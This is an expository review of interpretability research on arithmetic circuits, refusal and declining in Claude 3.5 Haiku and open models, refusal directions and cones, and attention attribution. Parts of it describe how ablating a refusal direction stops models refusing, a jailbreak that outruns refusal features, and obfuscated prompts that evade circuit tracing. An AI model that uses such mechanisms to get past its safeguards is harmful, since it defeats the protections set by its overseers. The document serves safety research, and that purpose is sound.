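Other researchers had already studied addition in open models and described it differently. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four arithmetic operations in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They found that a few attention heads bring the numbers to the last token, where neurons in the middle and late MLP layers produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to account for most of the behaviour on each operation.

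Nikankin and colleagues plotted these neurons over the operands and sorted them into types by the pattern each responds to, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180. About 91% of the neurons matched at least one type. Each neuron raises the score of the right answer only slightly, but several together can make it the most likely token. They call this a "bag of heuristics", something between an algorithm and memorised answers.

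Ablations support the idea that the patterns matter. Knocking out all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. Llama3-8B got some problems wrong because its neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total, even though these problems had more relevant heuristics on average than the ones it got right. The weak point of the account is the list of types, which the researchers drew up by hand after looking at the plots. A neuron counted as a match if the overlap was above 60%.

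Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started with how models represent numbers. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, they found that the internal state for a number a is well described by nine values: a itself, plus cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle. Together with the straight line for a, the circles form what they call a generalised helix.

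Adding numbers on a circle means adding angles, like moving a clock hand forward. On the circle with period 10, 36 is 0.6 of a turn and 59 is 0.9. Together they make 1.5 turns, which ends halfway round, at the position for 5. On the circle with period 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn make 0.95, the position for 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark argued that the models add this way, using the Clock algorithm known from earlier work on small transformers.

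To test the helix, they gave GPT-J a problem with a different first number, then replaced its internal state for that number with the helix for the original one. This raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real state and 6.13 when they used a summary of the state from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. The helix's nine values therefore contain most of the information about the number that GPT-J uses.

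How the models perform the addition itself is less clear. In GPT-J, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 seem to turn the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that these MLPs use the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate it in the model. The helix for the sum also explained less of Llama3.1-8B's behaviour than of GPT-J's, possibly because Llama3.1-8B has gated MLPs.

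| Description | Studied through | How 36 + 59 becomes 95 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics (Nikankin and colleagues) | Single neurons in four open models | Many neurons, each tied to a simple pattern, add a little to the score of 95 | Researchers defined the patterns by hand |
| Helix and Clock (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | The geometry of number representations in three open models | The angles of 36 and 59 add up on several circles | Nobody isolated the step that adds the angles |
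| Lookup graph (Ameisen and colleagues) | Transcoder features in Haiku and 18L | Lookup features supply the last digit and the rough size, and later features combine them | The lookup step may partly reflect the transcoder |

These accounts overlap despite their different names. The activation of a neuron that responds to numbers ending in 6 repeats every ten numbers, so it is also a wave with period 10. The line and the circle with period 100 represent a number's rough size. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed the overlap directly by describing GPT-J's most important neurons as sums of such waves, which preserved about 75% of the real neurons' performance.

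Ameisen and colleagues also found features in Haiku that match the heuristics of Nikankin and colleagues. They went further by showing how the heuristics feed one another, which turns the bag of heuristics into a "Graph of Heuristics". They regard their high- and low-precision pathways as essentially a version of the Clock method, but some important features don't fit it. For instance, some promote numbers that start with 9 or with 95, which a few waves cannot describe well.

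### The shattered-geometry objection

Researchers still disagree about whether the lookup table is in the model or only in the transcoder. In their joint replication, Lindsey and colleagues warned that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Transcoders are not trained to preserve the arrangement of the model's representations. If a model stores the last digit as an angle on a circle, a transcoder can replace the circle with ten features, one for each digit. Its output may be just as accurate, but the features no longer show that 9 is next to 0.

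For addition, attribution graphs contain lookup features for combinations of inputs, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark found that numbers were represented as a helix. The results differ partly because a graph traces a single prompt, while a helix becomes visible only when researchers compare many numbers.

Cross-layer transcoders may also favour lookup. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy model of Boolean logic whose true circuit is known. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that behaved the same way. If something similar happened with Haiku, the graph would make its addition look more like a table of memorised cases than it is, but the toy result does not show that this happened.

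On the other hand, a model can really divide a circle into pieces. InceptionV1's curve detectors, for example, divide the range of orientations among ten neurons. Anthropic researchers later studied a different task, in which a model has to judge when to break a line of fixed-width text. They could describe the model's position in the line either by which features were active or by an angle along a curved path.

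*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) is the closest attempt at a reconciliation for addition. The team found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP left it at 86%.

On an operand plot, each neuron looks like a heuristic because it responds to a repeating pattern of inputs. Together, these heuristics carry out the geometric calculation. The neurons form groups by period, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Each active neuron contributes an arrow on its circle, and the arrows add up to one that points to the answer. For 18 + 4, the neurons with period 5 together point to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

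This may also fill part of the gap that Kantamneni and Tegmark left. When Llama answers questions about months, weekdays or hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one total that depends on one input and another that depends on the other input. Multiplying the two totals would be a natural way to form products such as cos a cos b. On plain sums, however, both totals respond to both numbers, so the mechanism is less tidy.

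Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, which summarises the same work, explains why the model would need several circles. Neighbouring numbers are very close together on a circle with period 100, so 17 is easy to confuse with 16 or 18. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. Haiku deals with the same problem by combining the sum's rough size with its exact last digit.

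Llama also reuses these neurons for calendar questions. When asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the model's state from the sum 6 + 8 into other month questions, and Llama answered "February" about as reliably as it answers such questions normally. Copying that part of the state from month questions into ordinary sums produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time. This is a broader test of reuse than the journal swap in Haiku.

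*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that such a general circuit justifies trusting Llama on new sums, as long as the circuit continues to control the answer. That condition can fail, because Llama can compute the right sum and still answer incorrectly. On month questions that Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", copying its state into an ordinary addition prompt produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so Llama had often added correctly but failed to convert the number to the right month. The steering experiments also required a strength ten times the circles' natural size, and Goodfire calls the resulting explanation "compelling, but incomplete".

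Feucht and colleagues thus connect neurons to geometry in Llama, but they don't connect either to a lookup graph. One could test for a connection by training a transcoder on the same layer and checking where its lookup features write. If features such as "_6 + _9" and "_7 + _9" write to neighbouring points on the circle with period 10, the graph and the helix describe the same calculation, and the transcoder features just don't show how their outputs are arranged.

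### Labels that the plots corrected

Operand plots also gave Ameisen and colleagues a rare chance to check their feature labels. They had made numerous mistakes when labeling from text excerpts alone. For example, they thought one "_6 + _9" feature represented any sum ending in 5, because numbers ending in 5 tended to come right after the text where it was active. A feature for any sum ending in 5 would also be active on 7 + 8, where the "_6 + _9" feature is inactive, but excerpts chosen because a feature is active don't show where it is inactive.

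This mistake would have changed the explanation as well as the label. Without the lookup feature, Haiku would appear to compute the last digit of the sum from the two digits in one step, which the parallelogram constraint rules out. The researchers also had trouble telling apart rough-size features of different scales. Sometimes they couldn't tell whether a feature responded only to certain inputs or those inputs were just common in the data.

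The labels in the Dallas and rabbit graphs also come from text excerpts, but the swaps in those cases test the features' effects regardless of their exact meaning. Ameisen and colleagues expected refusal features to be much harder to label, as these come in dozens of gradations and can't be checked against a grid of 10,000 problems.

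## Refusing a harmful request and declining an unknown question

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses requests it recognises as dangerous and declines questions about names it doesn't recognise.

### Bleach and ammonia

Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach, or one for cleaning with ammonia. It refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off chloramine, a toxic gas. Neither word is alarming alone, so Haiku has to combine them to recognise the danger. Its refusals usually begin "I apologize", a habit it acquired in fine-tuning, so the researchers traced the graph back from the "I". The main path runs as follows:

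1. Features for the words "bleach" and "ammonia" activate features for the dangers of mixing cleaning products.
2. These activate "harmful request" features, with help from features that mark the text as a person's request to an assistant.
3. The "harmful request" features activate features for refusing, which in turn promote "I" as the first word of a refusal. The researchers describe the boundaries between these last groups as fuzzy.

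In a side branch of the graph, the assistant and refusal features inhibit some features that promote warning the user. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that training favoured the standard apology so strongly that it displaced a warning, which would otherwise be a reasonable reply.

The researchers tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time and reading Haiku's most likely response. Without the danger features, Haiku complied, though it added a warning later because the researchers had not suppressed any features on the words of its reply. Without the "harmful request" features, it didn't refuse immediately, but wrote something closer to a public safety notice than an advertisement. Without the features for the conversation format, it opened with a warning instead of an apology.

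The third result is the most informative because the graph predicts a warning once the inhibition is gone. Damage to the model could easily stop a refusal, but it would not obviously produce a warning. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar effect in Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open Google model, where ablating one set of refusal features at a late layer changed first-person refusals ("I cannot provide instructions") into third-person statements that the request or the substance is dangerous.

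### Features that recur across refusals

Lindsey and colleagues also examined the global weights, the connections between features that don't depend on the prompt. They found features for particular kinds of harm, such as assassination and blackmail, upstream of a general "harmful request" feature, and refusal features downstream of it in deeper layers. The upstream features also respond to these subjects outside conversations.

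The researchers then built attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from the SORRY-Bench dataset and ranked the features by average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and these had strong global connections to one another. The two findings are not fully independent, because the researchers adjusted the global weights for how features fire together, so features that are often active in the same refusals will tend to look strongly connected.

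Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about many kinds of harm from ordinary text, and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general "harmful request" category. In support, they note that transcoders trained only on pretraining data had very few refusal features. Fine-tuning may build on more existing refusal behavior than this implies, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that models already refuse a substantial amount before fine-tuning.

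In a separate study, Lindsey and colleagues examined one jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. They found that Haiku began to answer before its refusal features became strongly active. Attention partly explains refusals, but the graphs leave it out. A later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a refusal feature that interferes with where certain heads attend.

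### Declining by default

Michael Batkin is an invented person. Without the conversation format, Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", a natural guess because a sentence like this usually ends with a sport in ordinary text. When a user asks the same thing in a conversation, Haiku apologises and says it can't find a record of him.

In the graph for that apology, features related to sports promote naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. In other contexts, these "can't answer" features are active when the assistant questions a premise or lacks the information to reply. They get direct input from features that are active in nearly any conversation with an assistant, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku declines by default. They also get input from "unknown name" features, which seem to be on by default too, since a generic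 feature for first names helps activate them.

In text excerpts, the features labeled "unknown name" respond to last names in general. The researchers inferred from the features' role in the graph that they represent unfamiliar names. The label is therefore tentative, and the experiments on Haiku have to support it as well as the circuit.

If Haiku declines by default, something must turn that default off when the model can answer. When the researchers asked the same question about Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball". Features related to Jordan inhibit the "can't answer" features, both directly and by activating "known answer" and "known entity" features that also inhibit them. The "can't answer" and "unknown name" groups had 10% or less of the activity they had for Batkin.

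In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already used sparse autoencoders to find features for recognised and unrecognised entities, such as athletes and films. The autoencoders were trained on a base model, but the features also affected refusals in the chat version, so fine-tuning had apparently reused an existing mechanism. The Claude study adds a default of declining to answer and the inhibition that removes it. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the features disrupt attention heads that carry facts about an entity to the final token, an effect that a graph with frozen attention cannot show.

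### Making Haiku guess, and making it decline

Lindsey and colleagues changed each group of features on both prompts and recorded the most likely start of Haiku's reply.

| Person | Change | Strength | Most likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | – | Start of an apology (99.7%) |
| Batkin | Activate "known answer" | 5× | "Chess" (51%) |
| Batkin | Suppress "can't answer" or "unknown name" | −10× or −20× | "Chess" (39% or 88%) |
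| Jordan | None | – | "Basketball" (99.9%) |
| Jordan | Activate "can't answer" | 20× | Start of a refusal (54%) |
| Jordan | Suppress "known answer" | −20× | Words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | Activate "unknown name" | 20× | "Basketball" (99%) |

Chess is an odd answer for Michael Batkin, but it was already the most likely sport before any intervention, at 0.01%. The interventions therefore seem to have removed the refusal and revealed the model's existing guess, as expected from the graph.

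The last row of the table shows an intervention that failed. In the graph, "unknown name" features promote "can't answer" features, so strongly activating the "unknown name" features should have made Haiku decline to name Jordan's sport. Haiku still answered "Basketball", and the researchers could not get a refusal this way before the intervention broke the model. The "can't answer" features stayed at 8% of their Batkin level. Perhaps the "known answer" features, which were still fully active, cancelled the extra input. If so, partly suppressing them while activating "unknown name" should produce a refusal more easily than either change does alone.

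A wider problem is that the researchers needed interventions between 5 and 20 times the normal level of activity. In the Dallas experiments, −2 times was enough to change the answer, and the bleach-and-ammonia interventions used −2 or −3. The researchers concluded that the features and connections they had found capture only part of the mechanism. Activity this far from normal may also work through routes that Haiku doesn't ordinarily use, so the table is better evidence that these features can control the answer than that they usually do.

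### The Karpathy paper

A default that depends on recognising a name can fail when the model knows the name but not the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name one paper by Josh Batson, one of their co-authors. Haiku declined, and its "known answer" features were inactive. When they activated those features at five times the reference level, Haiku said that Batson had written several papers but named none. At fifteen times that level, Haiku called him an American author and credited him with a book on business ethics, "The Batson Principle".

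They then asked about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. This time, some of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active and inhibited the features for declining. Suppressing these "known answer" features strongly enough made Haiku decline. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku had recognised Karpathy's name and wrongly treated this as knowing one of his papers.

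Haiku's full reply complicates this explanation. After naming the wrong paper, it corrected itself and named "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-author. Since Haiku could retrieve a correct answer, the activation of the "known answer" features was arguably not an error. The circuit explains why Haiku answered, but not why it gave the wrong title first.

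Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about calling this self-knowledge. Haiku may only be using the familiarity of the name to guess what it is likely to know. It can also decline when it does know the answer. In another experiment, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers told Haiku 3.5 that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. When they told it that it was a graduate student, it gave the correct answer, 3√3.

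### Finding features that are switched off

The Jordan circuit is hard to find with an ordinary attribution graph, because the graph includes only active features. Haiku answers "Basketball" partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph has no nodes for them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature is active when its total input exceeds 1, and that the conversation format adds 3 on every prompt. For Batkin, "unknown name" features add 2, so the total is 5 and the feature is active. For Jordan, "known answer" features contribute −4, so the total is −1 and the feature is off. The −4 input allows Haiku to answer, but the graph for "Basketball" can't show it as an edge because the inactive feature has no node there.

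Researchers can still calculate the edge, because edges measure contributions to a feature's value before the threshold. But it is hard to know which feature to examine, since nearly all of the transcoder's millions of features are inactive on any one token. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search by taking pairs of contrasting prompts and looking for features active on at least one prompt of a pair. They found the "can't answer" group on the Batkin prompt, and could then add those features to the Jordan graph to see what was inhibiting them.

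This requires guessing in advance what is being suppressed, which gives up some of the method's main advantage, exploring without a hypothesis. It also limits safety work, because a graph can show why a model refused but can't easily show why it failed to refuse. Global weights don't solve the problem, because the reweighting that makes them readable handles inhibition badly. Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones switch on, though this could take many runs.

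The choice of pair also matters. The Jordan and Batkin prompts use the same sentence, so most of the difference between the two runs should come from the name. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, tested whether such matching helps, using a simpler method. They took the difference between Qwen3-4B's average internal states on questions it should decline and on questions it should answer, then steered the model along that difference. Differences from matched questions, such as one about a real novel and one about an invented novel, changed the model's behaviour more than those from unrelated sets of questions.

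### One direction or a cone

That simpler method comes from the best-known earlier result on refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a chat model's internal state over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

If r̂ is this vector scaled to length 1, a researcher can remove the direction from any internal state x by subtracting the part of x that lies along it:

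x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂.

The chat models in the study refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Refusals fell sharply when Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and token. When they added it, the models refused harmless instructions. The researchers concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

Unlike the bleach-and-ammonia graph, this result doesn't show how a model gets from two cleaning products to a refusal. But it is much better tested, because the same intervention worked on many prompts and several models.

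The word "single" has not held up as well as the experiments. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They described each region as a cone, the set of all vectors

v = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0,

where the vectors b are at right angles to one another. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones with up to five dimensions. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and removing them in turn. The two results are compatible on one point. A direction can be enough to switch refusal on without being the only one that would do so.

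Lindsey and colleagues consider their results consistent with a cone, because the output vectors of Haiku's recurring refusal features fall into several loose groups by meaning. This evidence is indirect, since a cross-layer transcoder often splits one concept into many features, and several groups could therefore appear even if Haiku used a single direction. Steering Haiku along vectors sampled from the groups would test the claim properly.

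### Refusal research in 2026

By late 2026, researchers had mostly moved from counting directions to asking which parts of refusal are shared. Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories of refusal, including crime, professional advice, missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities, in three open models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the directions for different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding almost any of them had much the same effect, pushing the models to refuse both harmful and harmless prompts. The refusals differed in wording; for example, one direction produced moral objections and another produced brief expressions of confusion.

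The directions may have had similar effects under steering partly because the intervention was so strong. In Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones, which left little room for differences. Removing directions showed the differences more clearly. Without the safety direction, the models largely stopped refusing on safety grounds but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Sparse autoencoders also found a small core of features shared across categories and many others specific to one or a few.

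*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) also traced the origin of the shared part, starting from a refusal direction at one layer and looking for the connections that produce it. On 64 harmful prompts, the model normally refused 93.8% of the time. Ablating the 3,000 highest-scoring of about 261,000 connections reduced this to 20.3%. After this ablation, restoring only the model's position along the refusal direction recovered 94% of the loss on a related measure, the odds of starting a refusal. Much of the circuit's effect therefore seems to pass through this direction, though the paper does not claim that all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

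Researchers disagree more about whether recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate steps, as they are in Haiku's graph. According to the literature summary in *Minionese* (2026), work from 2025 found separate directions for the two, and models could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had stopped them refusing it. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found a large overlap between the two directions in five models, with cosine similarities of 0.69 to 0.86. Some of that overlap could come from comparing directions that both concern the moment of decision, whereas the earlier work measured them at different tokens, harm in the instruction and refusal after it.

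Studies also disagree about how separate the routes to refusal are. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* divides Gemma's refusal direction into a part tied to harmful content and a part tied to deflecting questions about the model itself. Its ablations favour two distinct circuits over two detectors feeding one shared mechanism. Itai and colleagues, however, found that the directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests share a component, and that steering along one affects the others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-1.7B, the direction for admitting ignorance mostly promotes the opening words of a refusal and doesn't look like a general representation of what the model knows. Two kinds of refusal might therefore share a direction simply because they start with the same words.

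The same doubt applies to Haiku. Its two refusal graphs both draw on features for the conversation format and end at the word "I", but Lindsey and colleagues describe them as separate circuits. Anthropic could check the overlap by counting how many of the features that recur across the 200 harmful prompts are also active when Haiku declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays. Suppressing the shared features on both prompts would show whether they affect the decision to refuse or only the apology.

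## Induction, greater-than and multiple choice under the new method

All the Haiku graphs so far hold attention fixed. This worked for Ameisen and colleagues because they chose cases in which the interesting computation happens elsewhere, but they also found many prompts for which it made their graphs "essentially useless". Induction and IOI, two of the field's older examples, seem likely to be among them. Induction depends largely on where a model attends, and in GPT-2's IOI circuit the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. Greater-than, which researchers had also already worked out in GPT-2 small, suits the method better because it relies heavily on MLP layers.

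### "Aunt Sally" in Haiku

Given the induction prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", as a two-layer attention-only model would. In Haiku's attribution graph, features for "Sally" on the earlier token connect directly to "say Sally" features and to the output. The graph shows that Haiku copied the word, but not why it copied from that token instead of any other.

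Elhage and colleagues explained this step in 2021. An induction head finds "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word. Ameisen and colleagues granted that their result might be seen as "a kind of regression".

The replacement and completeness scores do not detect this problem because they take the attention patterns as given. A graph that only traces the output "Sally" back to the earlier token "Sally" can score very well on both.

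### Multiple choice and opposites

The missing step is harder to guess for a multiple-choice question than for induction, where a reader can draw on earlier work. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku chose B. According to the graph, it did so because of a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", with some contribution from a direct path from the letter itself. The graph doesn't show how Haiku picks 1945 over the other two years.

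The researchers searched manually and found three features that appear to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features affect the answer. The team guessed that the last token of the prompt attends to the option with the "correct answer" features and copies its letter. They also considered that Haiku might give each letter and its answer a shared tag, then use the tag to attend directly back to the letter. They could not tell from the graph which explanation was right.

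The antonym graph is otherwise informative but has the same gap in the middle. Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". The graph has edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, so the reversal of meaning, which is the whole task, happens on an edge. The researchers suspected that some attention heads turn a concept into its opposite, but they could not confirm this or explain what would activate such heads.

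### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where any two-digit number above 11 makes sense. According to Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, their main finding was that certain MLP neurons lower the scores of years before the start year and raise the scores of later years. The point at which a neuron switches from lowering to raising changes with the start year.

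Dunefsky and colleagues re-examined the greater-than circuit in 2024 using per-layer transcoders. The weights between transcoder features are the same for every input, so before running any prompts, a researcher can in principle work out which start years would activate a feature. The transcoder analysis therefore depends less on the choice of example than an attribution graph does.

Goodfire then trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 small and built an attribution graph for the 1711 sentence. The team took the features with the strongest effects on the ten likeliest answers. For each one, they plotted how much it raised or lowered every possible end year, for about 100 different start years. These are some of the features they picked out as clear or interesting:

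| Feature | Start years that activate it | Effect on end years |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all | Promotes years above about 12, especially above 60 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | Promotes 10 to 30 and suppresses later years |
| 349410 | Only 11 | Promotes years around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Promotes low years and suppresses high ones |
| 399423 | Odd years | Promotes even years and suppresses odd ones |
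| 475549 | Mostly years ending in 1 | Promotes years ending in 2 |

Few of these resemble the neurons from 2023. The top feature for the answer "18", number 425104, hardly responds to the start year, so it promotes 62 even after 1790. Others respond to the start year but cover only a narrow range. A feature that works only for 06 to 14 can't compare years in general, and GPT-2 would need many others like it for the rest of the century. Goodfire notes that some features look more like special-case lookups than the original neurons do. The same doubt arose over Haiku's addition, where a transcoder may have replaced a smooth calculation with a table.

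The parity feature is the strangest result. It ranks sixth out of 146 features by its effect on the answer "20", although whether a year is even has nothing to do with whether it is later. In ordinary text, the feature is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as on the "and" in "pros and cons" or the "or" in "right or wrong". Goodfire interprets it as an abstract feature for opposites, including odd and even.

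That appealing reading rests on a heatmap and a set of text excerpts, with no intervention. Anyone can check it from GPT-2's outputs, without a transcoder. If the feature matters, GPT-2 should favour even end years more after an odd start year than after an even one.

Some of the mess probably comes from Goodfire selecting features on a single prompt, the 1711 sentence, and using other years only to interpret them. Hanna, Liu and Variengien combined results from many prompts. Averaging over prompts might remove the distracting features. The plots also add up everything a feature writes to later layers and treat the total as a direct effect on the answer, which ignores how later features respond. For several features, the plots are inconsistent with the text excerpts.

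The attribution graph took much less work than the original study, and it shows features that favour larger numbers. But a newcomer who saw only this graph would struggle to work out the simple rule that the original study found.

### Where error nodes stop the trace

The transcoder's features for greater-than are too narrow, and in other cases it has no suitable features at all. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malicious software, disguised with scrambled spelling and random capital letters. Haiku refused, and the graph contains refusal-related features where the reply begins.

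The researchers could not trace those features back to the request because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. The computation those nodes leave unexplained presumably includes the steps where Haiku decoded the spelling and recognised the request as harmful.

The failure is not very surprising, because the transcoder learned from ordinary text and the prompt looks nothing like it. It still seriously limits safety work, because people trying to get past a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts on purpose. Unlike a missing explanation of attention, this failure is at least visible, because the error nodes appear in the graph and lower its replacement score.

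### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Anthropic published a repair for the attention problem in July 2025. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the attention score before the softmax, xᵀ·QK·y, where x is the vector at the token that attends and y the vector at a token it might attend to. Sparse autoencoders can rewrite each vector as a sum of features plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the product gives

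score = Σ over i and j of a_i · a_j · (f_iᵀ · QK · f_j) + terms with a bias or an error,

where a_i and f_i are the activity and direction of a feature on the attending side, called the query side, and a_j and f_j are those of a feature on the source side, called the key side. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. These terms are the QK attributions.

With 100 active features on each side, a single head has 10,000 terms for every pair of tokens, one for each pair of features. In practice, researchers sort the terms and read those at the top of the list.

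Explaining a token's score doesn't fully explain how much attention it gets, because the softmax makes that depend on the other tokens' scores too. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens, with scores of 4 and 1. The first gets 95% of the attention. If the second token's score rises to 4, the first drops to 50%, although its own score hasn't changed. Kamath and colleagues could examine the scores of competing tokens by hand, but they had no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

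They also had to work out which heads to examine. A transcoder feature can affect another feature several layers later through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so a signal has 13 ways to pass each layer (through one of the heads or past them all) and 2,197 ways to pass three layers, before counting the tokens it could stop at.

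To avoid this, the team put sparse autoencoder features at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then passes through at most one head at a time, and the contribution of head h, which they call its head loading, is

a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ · OV_h · v_s) · α_h.

Here a_s and a_t are the activities of the source and target features, v_s and v_t are their directions, and α_h is head h's attention from the target's token to the source's. Researchers use large head loadings to choose which heads' QK attributions to read.

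This solution gives up a strength of the original graphs, because effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. The team had also tried replacing the attention layers with trained substitutes, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graph.

### How much of the induction story comes back

Kamath and colleagues ran the "Aunt Sally" sentence again and recovered both steps of induction, though not quite in their textbook form.

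In the step that prepares the match, a group of heads carries information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where it becomes a feature for "the previous token was Aunt". These heads seem to attend from "Sally" to "Aunt" because "Sally" is a first name and "Aunt" is a title that comes before names. In the copying step, a small set of heads attends from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally". Their attention scores reflect a query for any name and a more specific query for the name of an aunt or uncle.

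The team tested the copying step by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" from only the input to the important heads' QK circuits. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for an aunt instead. This is good evidence because the change affected only where the heads attended, not what they could copy. The effect required steering roughly 3% to 10% of the heads. When the researchers froze the attention of all the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, so some heads apparently compensate when others fail, like the backup name movers in GPT-2.

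In the textbook version of induction, though, the match depends only on which token came before, so it works even on random strings, where searching for the names of aunts would not help. A second prompt, in which Haiku completes "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", is closer to that version. A feature for "Mary" on the query side interacts with a feature for "the token after Mary" on the key side. The aunt-or-uncle features also interact with each other, but hardly at all with the "Mary" features. Haiku therefore seems to add a literal match and a match by meaning.

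The account of the preparatory step is less complete. In small models, the head that prepares the match attends one position back. Many newer models encode position by adjusting the attention calculation, which QK attributions based on the residual stream don't capture, and Kamath and colleagues left position out. Yet if a text mentions both Aunt Sally and Uncle Bob, "Bob" has to attend to "Uncle" and not to "Aunt". Both words are titles, so position must help determine which one "Bob" attends to. Running a random string through Haiku would show how much of the mechanism still works without names or titles.

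*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) later used the same attributions to compare induction heads across Haiku's layers. Early-layer heads often copy literally, while middle-layer heads match more loosely, for instance across languages or between "aunt" and "uncle". In one poem, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query-side feature responds to an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key-side feature responds to a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break as a literal induction head would copy a word. This keeps the structure of the 2021 explanation but extends it from matching tokens to matching features, which the tiny models could not have shown.

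### The other attention cases revisited

For the French antonym, Kamath and colleagues found that a limited group of heads accounted for the edges from "small" to "large". Suppressing "opposite" features on the query side made "grand" much less likely, and Haiku began to produce words close in meaning to "small", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect. The heads therefore seem to reverse a meaning when the context requires an opposite.

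The multiple-choice result mostly confirmed the earlier guess. The important heads attend to "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers changed Haiku's choice by suppressing these features on the text of option B and injecting them into A or C. Although the new method filled the attention gap, they still could not explain how Haiku recognises 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features draw on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hide the rest.

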